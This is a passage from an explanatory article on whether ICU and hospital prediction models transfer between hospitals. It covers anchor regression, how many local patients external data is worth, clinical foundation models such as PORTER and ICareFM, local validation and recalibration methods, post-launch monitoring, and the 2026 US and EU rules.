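Ordinary regression selects the first model because it fits the training patients better. Anchor regression with γ = 2 selects the second, which fits them slightly less well but has errors that differ less between hospitals. In theory, this protects the model against new hospitals that differ from the training hospitals in the same ways that the training hospitals differ from one another, but more strongly. A larger γ protects against larger differences.

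The guarantee holds only for linear models. Londschien and colleagues also built a version with decision trees, which usually predict better than linear models on ICU data. Trees also have a practical advantage at unusual hospitals, because their predictions stay constant for values beyond the training range, while a linear model's keep rising or falling.

They trained on six main datasets, always leaving out the one they tested on, and kept three others only for testing because they expected them to be the most different: NWICU from Chicago, the Chinese children's dataset PIC, and the Zigong dataset of patients with suspected infection. For forecasts of creatinine 24 hours ahead, the penalty reduced the tree model's squared error by about 1% on four datasets and 3% on PIC. For predictions of severe kidney injury, it raised the AUPRC by about 4% on PIC and 1% on some of the others.

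Because these gains look tiny, the researchers estimated how many local patients a hospital would need to train its own model to the same accuracy. The best penalty roughly doubled that number for MIMIC-III with trees, and for eICU, SICdb and Zigong with linear models. Once a model is good, a 1% reduction in error can match the effect of adding many local patients, because a local model improves very slowly at that stage.

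The gains just described depend on choosing γ well, which requires comparing how different values perform at the target hospital. The researchers also tried choosing γ without that information, by leaving out each training dataset in turn and picking the value that worked best on average. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which suited the main datasets but was too low for the most unusual ones. The method is therefore least helpful for hospitals very unlike the training hospitals, even though they have the most to gain from the penalty.

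It is also unclear why the method works. In theory, the anchor (the variable that marks where groups of patients differ) should be fixed beforehand, as the dataset is. But when Londschien and colleagues used diagnosis codes, which hospitals assign at the end of a stay, the penalty still helped on some datasets. Even treating every patient as a separate group helped. They reasonably see this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that the penalty may do something more general than correct for differences between hospitals.

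### How many local patients are other hospitals' records worth?

Londschien and colleagues also tested models on different amounts of local data. They took random samples of patients from the target dataset, starting with 25 patients and gradually increasing the number, with 20 samples at each size. For each sample, they compared using the external model unchanged, refitting it on the local patients, and training a new model on the local patients alone.

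With very few local patients, using the external model unchanged worked best, because refitting it mostly added noise. With more patients, refitting it worked best. With a large number, the hospital did best to train its own model on local data alone. The researchers call these regimes domain generalisation, domain adaptation and the data-rich regime.

Refitting is a compromise between the old model and the new data. For a linear model, they minimised

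Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + α · ‖β − β_source‖²

over the local patients, where β_source holds the external model's weights. A large α keeps the new weights close to the old ones, and a small α lets the local data decide.

For decision trees, they kept the rules that sort patients into branches and changed only the numbers at the ends of the branches. Suppose a branch for patients with high creatinine and little urine adds 0.8 to the predicted risk score, but the estimate from local patients in that branch is 0.4. If the old value gets 60% of the weight, the new value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.64. A branch that no local patient reaches keeps its old value. Changing only these numbers takes far fewer patients than learning new rules, but it limits how closely the model can fit a hospital with plenty of data.

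For five of the six main datasets, a model trained on external data did as well as one trained on about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the outcome. A hospital with fewer patients than that would do better with the external model. Once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients, the external data added nothing, even when the external model was refitted. Other hospitals' records helped less in SICdb, from Salzburg, which was the least similar of the main datasets.

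The main datasets supplied between about 140,000 and 285,000 external training patients, depending on which one the researchers left out. One local patient was therefore as useful for training as ten to 200 patients from elsewhere. For the Chinese children's hospital, the external data were only as useful as about 100 local patients for forecasting lactate or creatinine. That hospital's dataset contains about 1,500 ICU stays a year, so it would treat 100 patients in less than a month.

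Few adult units treat enough patients to do without outside data. The 60-bed unit in Bern recorded 33,586 stays in about nine years, or about 3,700 a year. At that rate, it would take less than three years to reach 10,000 stays but more than 13 to reach 50,000, and by then the oldest records might be out of date. Smaller hospitals would probably remain in the first two regimes for most purposes.

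The upper figures are also less certain than the lower ones. Only eICU and MIMIC-IV had more than 50,000 training patients, so for the other datasets the researchers had to extend their curves beyond the data. And they divided patients at random, so the local models were trained and tested on patients from the same years. A hospital has to apply its own model to future patients, which is harder. External data might therefore stay useful for longer than these results suggest.

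Bohlen and colleagues had data on 25,062 patients in Dresden, where the best local model for predicting length of stay clearly beat the best one imported from Boston. This fits the idea that a hospital with that much data can manage without imported models, although they imported models from only one hospital. In a summary of the study, TU Dresden (2026) adds that simple, interpretable models needed less local data than complex ones. A hospital with a few thousand patients may therefore be able to rely on its own data sooner if it uses a simple model rather than a neural network.

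### Foundation models

Foundation models can pool records from more patients. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, then applied or adapted to many tasks. It usually learns by predicting one part of a patient's record from another, which needs no labels, so its developers can use every patient's record, including those with no defined outcome.

A model's performance at a new hospital still depends on which hospital supplied its training records. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* compared models trained on records from Stanford, the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids), and the Boston patients in MIMIC. The Stanford model had a higher average AUROC than the Boston model when tested in Toronto, and a higher average AUROC than the Toronto model when tested in Boston. Both results held whether or not the researchers continued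 the training on local records. One likely reason is that Stanford treats both children and adults, while SickKids treats only children and the MIMIC patients are mostly adults.

A more basic obstacle is that hospitals use different codes for the same event. Most of these models have a fixed vocabulary, in which each entry stands for an event such as "creatinine in the third-highest of ten bands". If a new hospital records that event under another code, the model has no entry for it and skips it. *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that avoids this by reading a short description of each event. A language model converts the description into numbers, so "serum creatinine" and "creatinine, blood" get similar numbers even though their codes differ.

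PORTER handles measured values separately. Where the hospital supplies a normal range, the model converts each value to

(value − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

so that 0 is the bottom of the normal range and 1 is the top. A creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL in an adult with a normal range of 0.6 to 1.2 becomes 0.5. In a small child with a range of 0.2 to 0.5, the same value becomes 2.3, far above normal. This could reduce the problem of adult models that mistake a dangerous value in a child for an ordinary one.

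The researchers trained PORTER and a matching fixed-vocabulary model on 2.1 million SickKids patients. They tested both at SickKids, then retested PORTER on the same patients' records with the hospital's internal names in place of the standard ones, and finally tested both models in Boston. The table shows average AUROCs over 74 tasks in Toronto and 36 in Boston.

| Test | PORTER | Fixed vocabulary | Trained on the test data's own codes |
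| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toronto, names used in training | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Toronto, the hospital's internal names | 0.848 | Cannot run | 0.873 |
| Boston | 0.823 | 0.810 | 0.848 |

The second row isolates the effect of names, since the patients and outcomes were the same. Renaming the events lowered PORTER's performance by 0.036, nearly as much as the average loss at a new hospital in the 2025 review of ICU models. A model trained on the internal names also lost 0.011, so part of the drop came from the names themselves. Most of it came from the mismatch, which can arise whenever a hospital builds a model on cleaned research data and then connects it to its live system.

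In Boston, the fixed-vocabulary model had to discard 69% of events, even though both hospitals had converted their records to the same standard, OMOP. It still scored 0.810, much better than I would expect from a model that ignores two-thirds of the record. PORTER discarded no events and closed about a third of the performance gap between the fixed-vocabulary model and one trained in Boston.

 

A likely explanation is that Guo and colleagues fitted the last step of each prediction, a logistic regression, on Boston patients with known outcomes, so local data helped both models. In another version of PORTER, they replaced the descriptions with random numbers, and the AUROC in Boston was still 0.812. The language model's encoding of medical terms therefore added only about 0.011 there. It mattered much more in the renaming test, where using random numbers instead reduced the AUROC to 0.780.

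Making a foundation model larger does not necessarily help. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) trained RAVEN, a model that predicts everything recorded at a patient's next visit, on records from about 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. Larger versions eventually began to overfit, and a version with 144 million parameters was close to the best size for the data. Hospitals have far less data than the companies that train language models on internet text, so the number of patients limits how large a model can usefully be.

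RAVEN forecasts diseases over years rather than deterioration in an ICU. Without training for any particular disease, it reached an average AUROC of 0.780 for seven diseases two years ahead, compared with 0.767 for a model tuned to each one. The tuned model had the higher AUPRC, 0.046 against 0.040. These patients came from NYU, so the scores are not evidence that RAVEN works at other hospitals. The researchers also ran it unchanged on Stanford records and report that it could generalise even though some codes had no match.

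Chronic diagnoses recur across visits, so a model can score well on tests by repeating diagnoses already in the record. RAVEN's training gives less weight to repeated events, and its tests of disease prediction leave out patients who already have the diagnosis.

### ICareFM and the German result

ICareFM is the largest foundation model for intensive care. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2025) describes its training on 650,000 stays from the United States, Europe and China, with more than a billion measurements. The model learns to predict the time until an event, such as a patient's lactate passing a certain level. Nobody has to label the data because that time can be read from later in the record. This training also lets the model predict some outcomes it was not specifically trained to predict, and the team reports that it consistently beat conventional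 models, including at hospitals not included in its training data.

The 2025 version was a preview, and the team released the full preprint on 2 April 2026. The team also plans to put its harmonised dataset on PhysioNet, which would let others check the results. In September 2025, when neither the team's model nor its code was open, Jagd and colleagues released an open foundation model for ICU data. Their model transferred to a dataset outside its training sources and to a new task, and it outperformed ordinary models most when local data was scarce.

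The early ICareFM results agreed fairly well with the three regimes. Londschien and colleagues, whose study shares several researchers with ICareFM, report that the model was about as accurate at a new hospital as one trained on several thousand of that hospital's own patients. They also report a "square-root" rule from the ICareFM work: quadrupling the external data brings about the same gain as doubling the local data. By that rule, a developer would need 16 times as much external data to match the gain from increasing a hospital's own data from 5,000 to 20,000 patients.

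A result from August 2026 seems to contradict the regimes study, in which external data stopped helping at 10,000 to 50,000 patients. CAIM (2026), a medical AI centre in Vienna, announced a talk by Moritz Fuchs, one of ICareFM's developers, on a test at Robert Bosch Krankenhaus in Germany. The team combined the hospital's records with 15 other datasets, totalling over 1.1 million stays, and compared ICareFM with local models on seven tasks. An adapted version of ICareFM outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays.

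The figures conflict partly because their units differ. The German figure counts stays, while the regimes study counts patients, some of whom have more than one stay. There are about 1.4 stays per patient in MIMIC-IV and 1.15 in AmsterdamUMCdb. At those rates, 60,000 stays would be about 42,000 to 52,000 patients, which is around the top of the earlier range.

The announcement describes the aim as testing whether ICareFM can generalise without retraining, but the result against 60,000 stays is for a version the team had adapted in stages. If the adaptation used the hospital's own records, the fair comparison is with a refitted external model, not an unchanged one. The result would then show that external data still help a large hospital, but not that a small hospital could do equally well using ICareFM without adaptation.

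The adaptation method could explain why external data helped for longer. The refitted trees in the regimes study kept all their old questions, so a new local model was bound to outperform them once it had enough patients. Adaptation can change far more of a neural network while keeping what it learned elsewhere, which would increase the number of local patients needed before external data stops helping.

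The larger amount of training data probably explains less of the difference. The 1.1 million stays are about 2.5 times the number in the nine datasets, which under the square-root rule would make external data about 1.6 times as valuable. That would raise the earlier range of 1,500 to 15,000 patients to roughly 2,400 to 24,000, still well below the German figure.

The local models may also have been weak. The announcement doesn't describe them or say by how much ICareFM outperformed them, and the people who tested ICareFM also helped to build it. A stronger comparison would be with a foundation model trained only on the German hospital's records. Burkhart and colleagues made a similar comparison at three US health systems, where adding the other two systems' records raised the average AUROC of such a model by only 0.006. If a local foundation model in Germany came equally close to ICareFM,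 most of the advantage would come from the way the model learns, and a large hospital could get it using only its own records.

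## What should a hospital check before using a model built elsewhere?

Few hospitals can build local models from 60,000 stays and compare them with an imported one. Most have to decide whether to use a model built elsewhere. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the fewest patients, such as checking the model's inputs, because an input error makes every later result misleading.

### Do the inputs and the outcome mean the same thing?

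The hospital first has to find each of the model's inputs in its own records. De Hond and colleagues tested Pacmed's Amsterdam tool in Leiden, where the hospital used record software from a different company. Leiden's staff also recorded the Glasgow Coma Scale at a different frequency, and some measurements, such as troponin, had different typical values. The team matched the inputs one by one before retraining the model and kept only those with reliable data.

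A hospital should ask the people who enter the data what they mean by each item, because staff may record items with the same name differently. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours. About 20% of the variation in whether a patient was recorded as using hormonal therapy came from which clinician had examined her. A survey later showed that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Even a more careful measurement than the original can make predictions worse, because the model's weights were fitted to the less careful one.

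A hospital should also check which outcomes the test covered. The Leiden test covered only patients who moved from the ICU to an ordinary ward. It left out 2,198 admissions that ended with a move to a medium care unit, which monitors patients almost as closely as an ICU. A hospital that used the tool for such patients would have no evidence that it works for them.

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) point out in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that many ICU patients die after doctors stop treatment. Even a model of ICU deaths therefore partly predicts the decision to stop treatment, which depends on the patient's wishes and on local practice.

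### Running the model silently

The hospital can next run the model on its past records, and then on live data without showing anyone the predictions. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues recommend this sequence in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023). During the live run, alerts cannot influence the outcomes, as in Mass General Brigham's test of Epic's second sepsis model.

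A silent run can reveal faults that tests on past records miss. For example, a laboratory result may reach the live system an hour after its timestamp, or under an internal name that doesn't match any of the model's inputs.

Some of these checks take only days, because they don't require patients' outcomes. The hospital can count how often each input is missing, compare typical values with those in the training data and see how many alerts the model would have raised. Creatinine recorded in the wrong units would show up in the first few patients.

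### How many outcomes are enough?

Measuring accuracy takes longer because it requires enough patients who have the outcome. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) report two common rules of thumb in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. The first is to have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it to estimate the AUROC and calibration slope. The second is to have 200 of each to draw a calibration curve.

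They consider these rules a starting point. To show how misleading a small test can be, they simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with predicted risks below 5%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 0 to 30%.

Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the number for each model. Their example model predicts whether patients hospitalized with COVID-19 will deteriorate, and 43% of them did.

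| What the test should measure | Width of the 95% interval | Patients | Events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.10 | 347 | 149 |
| Observed cases divided by expected cases | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.30 | 949 | 408 |

A test meant to do all three needs 949 patients. The calculation assumes that researchers can guess the model's performance and the spread of its predictions in advance. A method that allows for uncertainty in those guesses requires slightly more patients. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025), it required 1,181 patients for the same COVID-19 model, compared with 1,056 using the method of Riley and colleagues.

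Rarer outcomes need many more patients. For the ratio of observed to expected cases, the formula is

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

where φ is the share of patients with the outcome and SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. The 423 patients in the table correspond to an SE of 0.056. With the same SE and a death rate of 8%, the hospital would need about 3,670 patients, of whom 293 die. An ICU with 500 admissions a year would take more than seven years to collect them. After one year it would have 40 deaths, and even a perfectly calibrated model could easily show a ratio anywhere between 0.74 and 1.35.

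A small hospital can therefore detect a model that predicts twice the true risk, but not one that is wrong by a fifth. Adding past records to the silent run helps if care has not changed much.

### Ranking and calibration, overall and by group

With enough events, the hospital can calculate the AUROC and draw a calibration curve. Van Calster and colleagues reject fixed pass marks, such as an AUROC above 0.7 or 0.8, as having no scientific basis. They cite a test of 104 heart-disease models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank by risk.

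A model can work badly for one group of patients even when its overall result is good. Surgical patients made up 79% of the Leiden admissions, and the final retrained model had an AUROC of 0.79 for them. For internal-medicine patients it was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.79, so the model could be useless for that group or as good as it is for surgical patients. Leiden had recorded only 45 readmissions or deaths among internal-medicine patients in nine years, so another year of data would not settle the question. Doctors should give the model's predictions little weight for these patients until there is better evidence.

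The same problem affects checks for unequal performance by sex, age or ethnicity. Each group needs roughly as many events as a test of the whole hospital, and few hospitals have that many in their smaller groups.

### Choosing an alert threshold

The silent run also shows how much work each threshold would create. In an invented example, a hospital runs a kidney-injury model silently for 26 weeks on 1,000 patients, each counted once, and 100 of them develop the injury.

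| Alert threshold | Patients flagged | Flagged per week | Injuries caught | Share of flagged patients with the injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 350 | 13.5 | 90 | 26% |
| 20% | 220 | 8.5 | 74 | 34% |
| 40% | 90 | 3.5 | 40 | 44% |

If staff can examine ten flagged patients a week, 20% is the lowest of these thresholds that they can manage. The hospital then has to decide whether catching 74 of the 100 injuries justifies the work. If not, it needs more staff or a better model, since a lower threshold would produce more alerts than staff have time to answer. If the model makes hourly predictions, the hospital should also count repeat alerts.

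The hospital should not simply copy another hospital's threshold, since even Epic's locally adapted sepsis model needed very different ones in different health systems.

### Recalibrating the risks

If the model ranks patients well but its risks are too high or too low, recalibration may be enough. Suppose 20% of patients died at the training site and 8% die at the target site. The simplest correction works with log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The correction adds the difference between the two hospitals' log-odds of death to every prediction:

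ln(0.08/0.92) − ln(0.20/0.80) = −2.442 + 1.386 = −1.056

A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has log-odds of ln(0.30/0.70), or −0.847. Adding −1.056 gives −1.903, which converts back to a risk of 13%.

| Original prediction | Corrected prediction |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 4% |
| 30% | 13% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 80% | 58% |

The correction changes the predicted risks but not the AUROC. To keep flagging the same patients, a hospital with an alert threshold of 30% must lower it to 13%.

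This shortcut is correct only if the death rate is all that has changed. Patients who die at the target site must resemble those who die at the training site, and the same must be true of survivors. If fewer patients die at the target site because they are younger and less ill, a model that already accounts for age and illness may be about right with an average prediction of 8%. The correction would then turn a correct prediction of 8% into 3%.

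A hospital with enough recorded outcomes should estimate the correction from its own patients. The usual formula is

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

Changing *a* moves all the risks up or down, and a *b* below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.8, a prediction of 90% becomes 85% and one of 2% becomes 4%. Isotonic regression instead sorts patients by predicted risk and replaces the predictions with a series of steps that never go down. It can correct errors of almost any shape, but with few events the steps may reflect chance.

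### Retraining the model: the Leiden example

Recalibration can't fix a model that ranks patients' risk poorly, so De Hond and colleagues retrained the Amsterdam tool in three rounds, using more of Leiden's records each time. They tested each version on patients from 2018 and 2019.

| Training data | AUROC in Leiden |
| --- | --- |
| Amsterdam | 0.72 |
| Leiden, 2011 to 2015 | 0.79 |
| Leiden, 2011 to 2017 | 0.79 |
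| Leiden, 2011 to 2019, tested by cross-validation | 0.79 |

The original model had scored 0.78 in Amsterdam, so retraining raised its performance in Leiden to about the same level. Adding records from 2016 and 2017 did not improve it further.

Even the models trained in Leiden needed recalibration. Their predicted risks were too extreme and, on average, too low. Isotonic regression brought the calibration slope close to 1. It also reduced the team's measure of the gap between predicted and observed risks from 0.02 to 0.01, a useful improvement when only 5.7% of patients have the outcome.

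To find out how much retraining would help in practice, the team compared the recalibrated Amsterdam model with the retrained one. At a risk threshold of 5%, the net benefit was about 0.03 for the Amsterdam model and 0.035 for the retrained one. The difference is equivalent to catching about five more readmissions or deaths per 1,000 discharges, with no extra false alerts. This is a real but modest gain for a lot of work, and a hospital with fewer records might reasonably stop at recalibration. (Two members of the team worked for Pacmed.)

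### Monitoring after the launch

A model that passes these checks can still go out of date. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The model went from predicting 1.4 times the actual number of deaths to 2.7 times. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no consistent decline, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem.

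Kidney-injury models built on US veterans' records from 2003 similarly kept an AUROC near 0.75 until 2012, but increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury became less common.

Missing inputs and the number of alerts are worth checking every week because they can quickly reveal a software fault. A small ICU may have only three or four deaths a month, so it should judge calibration over a year or more. The hospital should repeat these checks after any change in record software, laboratory methods or admission policy.

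Monitoring gets harder once staff act on the alerts, because successful treatment makes the model seem to overestimate risk. A hospital that recalibrates automatically would lower the predictions for patients like those the alerts had helped, and staff might stop treating such patients in time. Before changing the model, the hospital should find out how staff responded to the alerts.

### What is validation for?

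Researchers disagree about how useful it is to test a model at another hospital. Futoma and colleagues question whether a model needs to work everywhere. They imagine a large hospital that builds a model to predict a contagious infection and uses it to prevent outbreaks. A rural partner adopts the model, but it fails because the large hospital has a policy restricting antibiotics and the rural one doesn't. This is no reason for the large hospital to stop using the model. In their view, the demand for universal models often leads to models that are mediocre at many hospitals instead of good at one.

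They still require a model to work on future patients at its own hospital. They also think methods may transfer better than models, so the rural hospital could follow the same steps with its own data. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah of Stanford, one of Youssef's co-authors, similarly proposes sharing recipes for useful local models.

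Youssef and colleagues would replace external validation with local validation before every launch and at regular intervals afterwards. They argue that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. They would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients and care differ so much between those cities.

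They make a strong case for local testing but overstate what it can do when they write that it can robustly assess whether a model is useful and fair. A silent run can't show how staff will respond to alerts, and Leiden had too few internal-medicine patients to tell whether its model worked for that group.

Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is ever simply "validated", but they want more external tests, in more places. They cite a model for predicting death from COVID-19, which was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 0.65 times as many patients died as the model predicted. In a new group, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so the average is a poor basis for predicting how accurate the model will be at any one hospital. Only tests in many places could have revealed this spread. They also object to journals requiring one external validation in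 every paper that presents a new model, because researchers may then report whichever setting gave a good result.

The best argument for keeping external validation is that small hospitals can't replace it with local testing. An ICU with 500 admissions a year would need most of a decade to measure a model's calibration precisely, and it may have nobody who can do the analysis. Youssef and colleagues reply that even a little local data is valuable. It is enough to find broken inputs and correct large errors, but not to choose between two reasonable models.

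Outside tests also let a hospital reject a poor model before paying for it. The 2021 Michigan study of Epic's first sepsis model was a local check for Michigan and an external one for hundreds of other hospitals, many of which could not have done it themselves. When choosing which model to buy, a hospital learns more from external results at similar hospitals than from a local check, but the reverse is true when it decides whether and how to use the model. Despite the contrast in their papers' titles, all three groups want hospitals to keep checking models after launch.

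### How many hospitals check?

Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they test them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using such models in 2024. The table covers those hospitals.

| Check | At least some models | All or most models |
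| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

Nearly all the other hospitals answered "don't know", which is worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology. The answers also don't show how thorough the checks were, and a hospital that looked at 50 patients could have answered yes. About half of the hospitals replied, and those that test their models may have been more willing to take part.

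Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes an earlier study of the 2023 survey, which found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Chang and colleagues give similar figures, 63% and 44%, for hospitals that checked all or most of their models that year. The earlier study probably counted only those hospitals, so comparing its 61% with the 82% for 2024 would greatly exaggerate the improvement. The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

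Small and independent hospitals lag in both using and testing predictive models. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used them, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems, and the independent hospitals that did were less likely to report local checks. Four-fifths of hospitals with predictive models had at least one from the company that supplied their record software.

### What the rules require in late 2026

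The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts many tools if a clinician can independently review the reasons for their advice, and the FDA loosened its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The FDA's device rules apply mainly to the manufacturer and don't require each hospital to test a model on its own patients. De Hond and colleagues noted in 2023 that neither FDA approval nor the European CE mark required evidence that a model works at new hospitals. They cite an analysis that found reports of testing at more than one site for fewer than a third of FDA-approved machine-learning models.

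The EU's AI Act will put some duties on hospitals themselves. It classes AI as high-risk when the AI is part of a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. Hospitals that use such a system will have to monitor it, assign trained people to oversee it and make sure that any input data they control suit its purpose. The act, as passed in 2024, applied these rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028, so hospitals should check which date applies.

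In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It advises hospitals to assess a tool's risks and biases and to monitor its quality after launch. The guidance is voluntary, so hospitals can ignore it without losing accreditation.

Since January 2025, US rules have required certified record software with a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about that tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These "model cards" cover the data the tool learned from, how its developers validated it, how well it performs and which patients it is meant for. A hospital needs this information for the first step of a local check, but the certification rules are about to require less of it.

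In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule that eliminates the model cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, fewer than the 34 that ONC had proposed to remove in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Under the final version of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the changes take effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027. After that, a hospital that wants to know how a vendor trained and tested its model may have to require that information as a condition of purchase.
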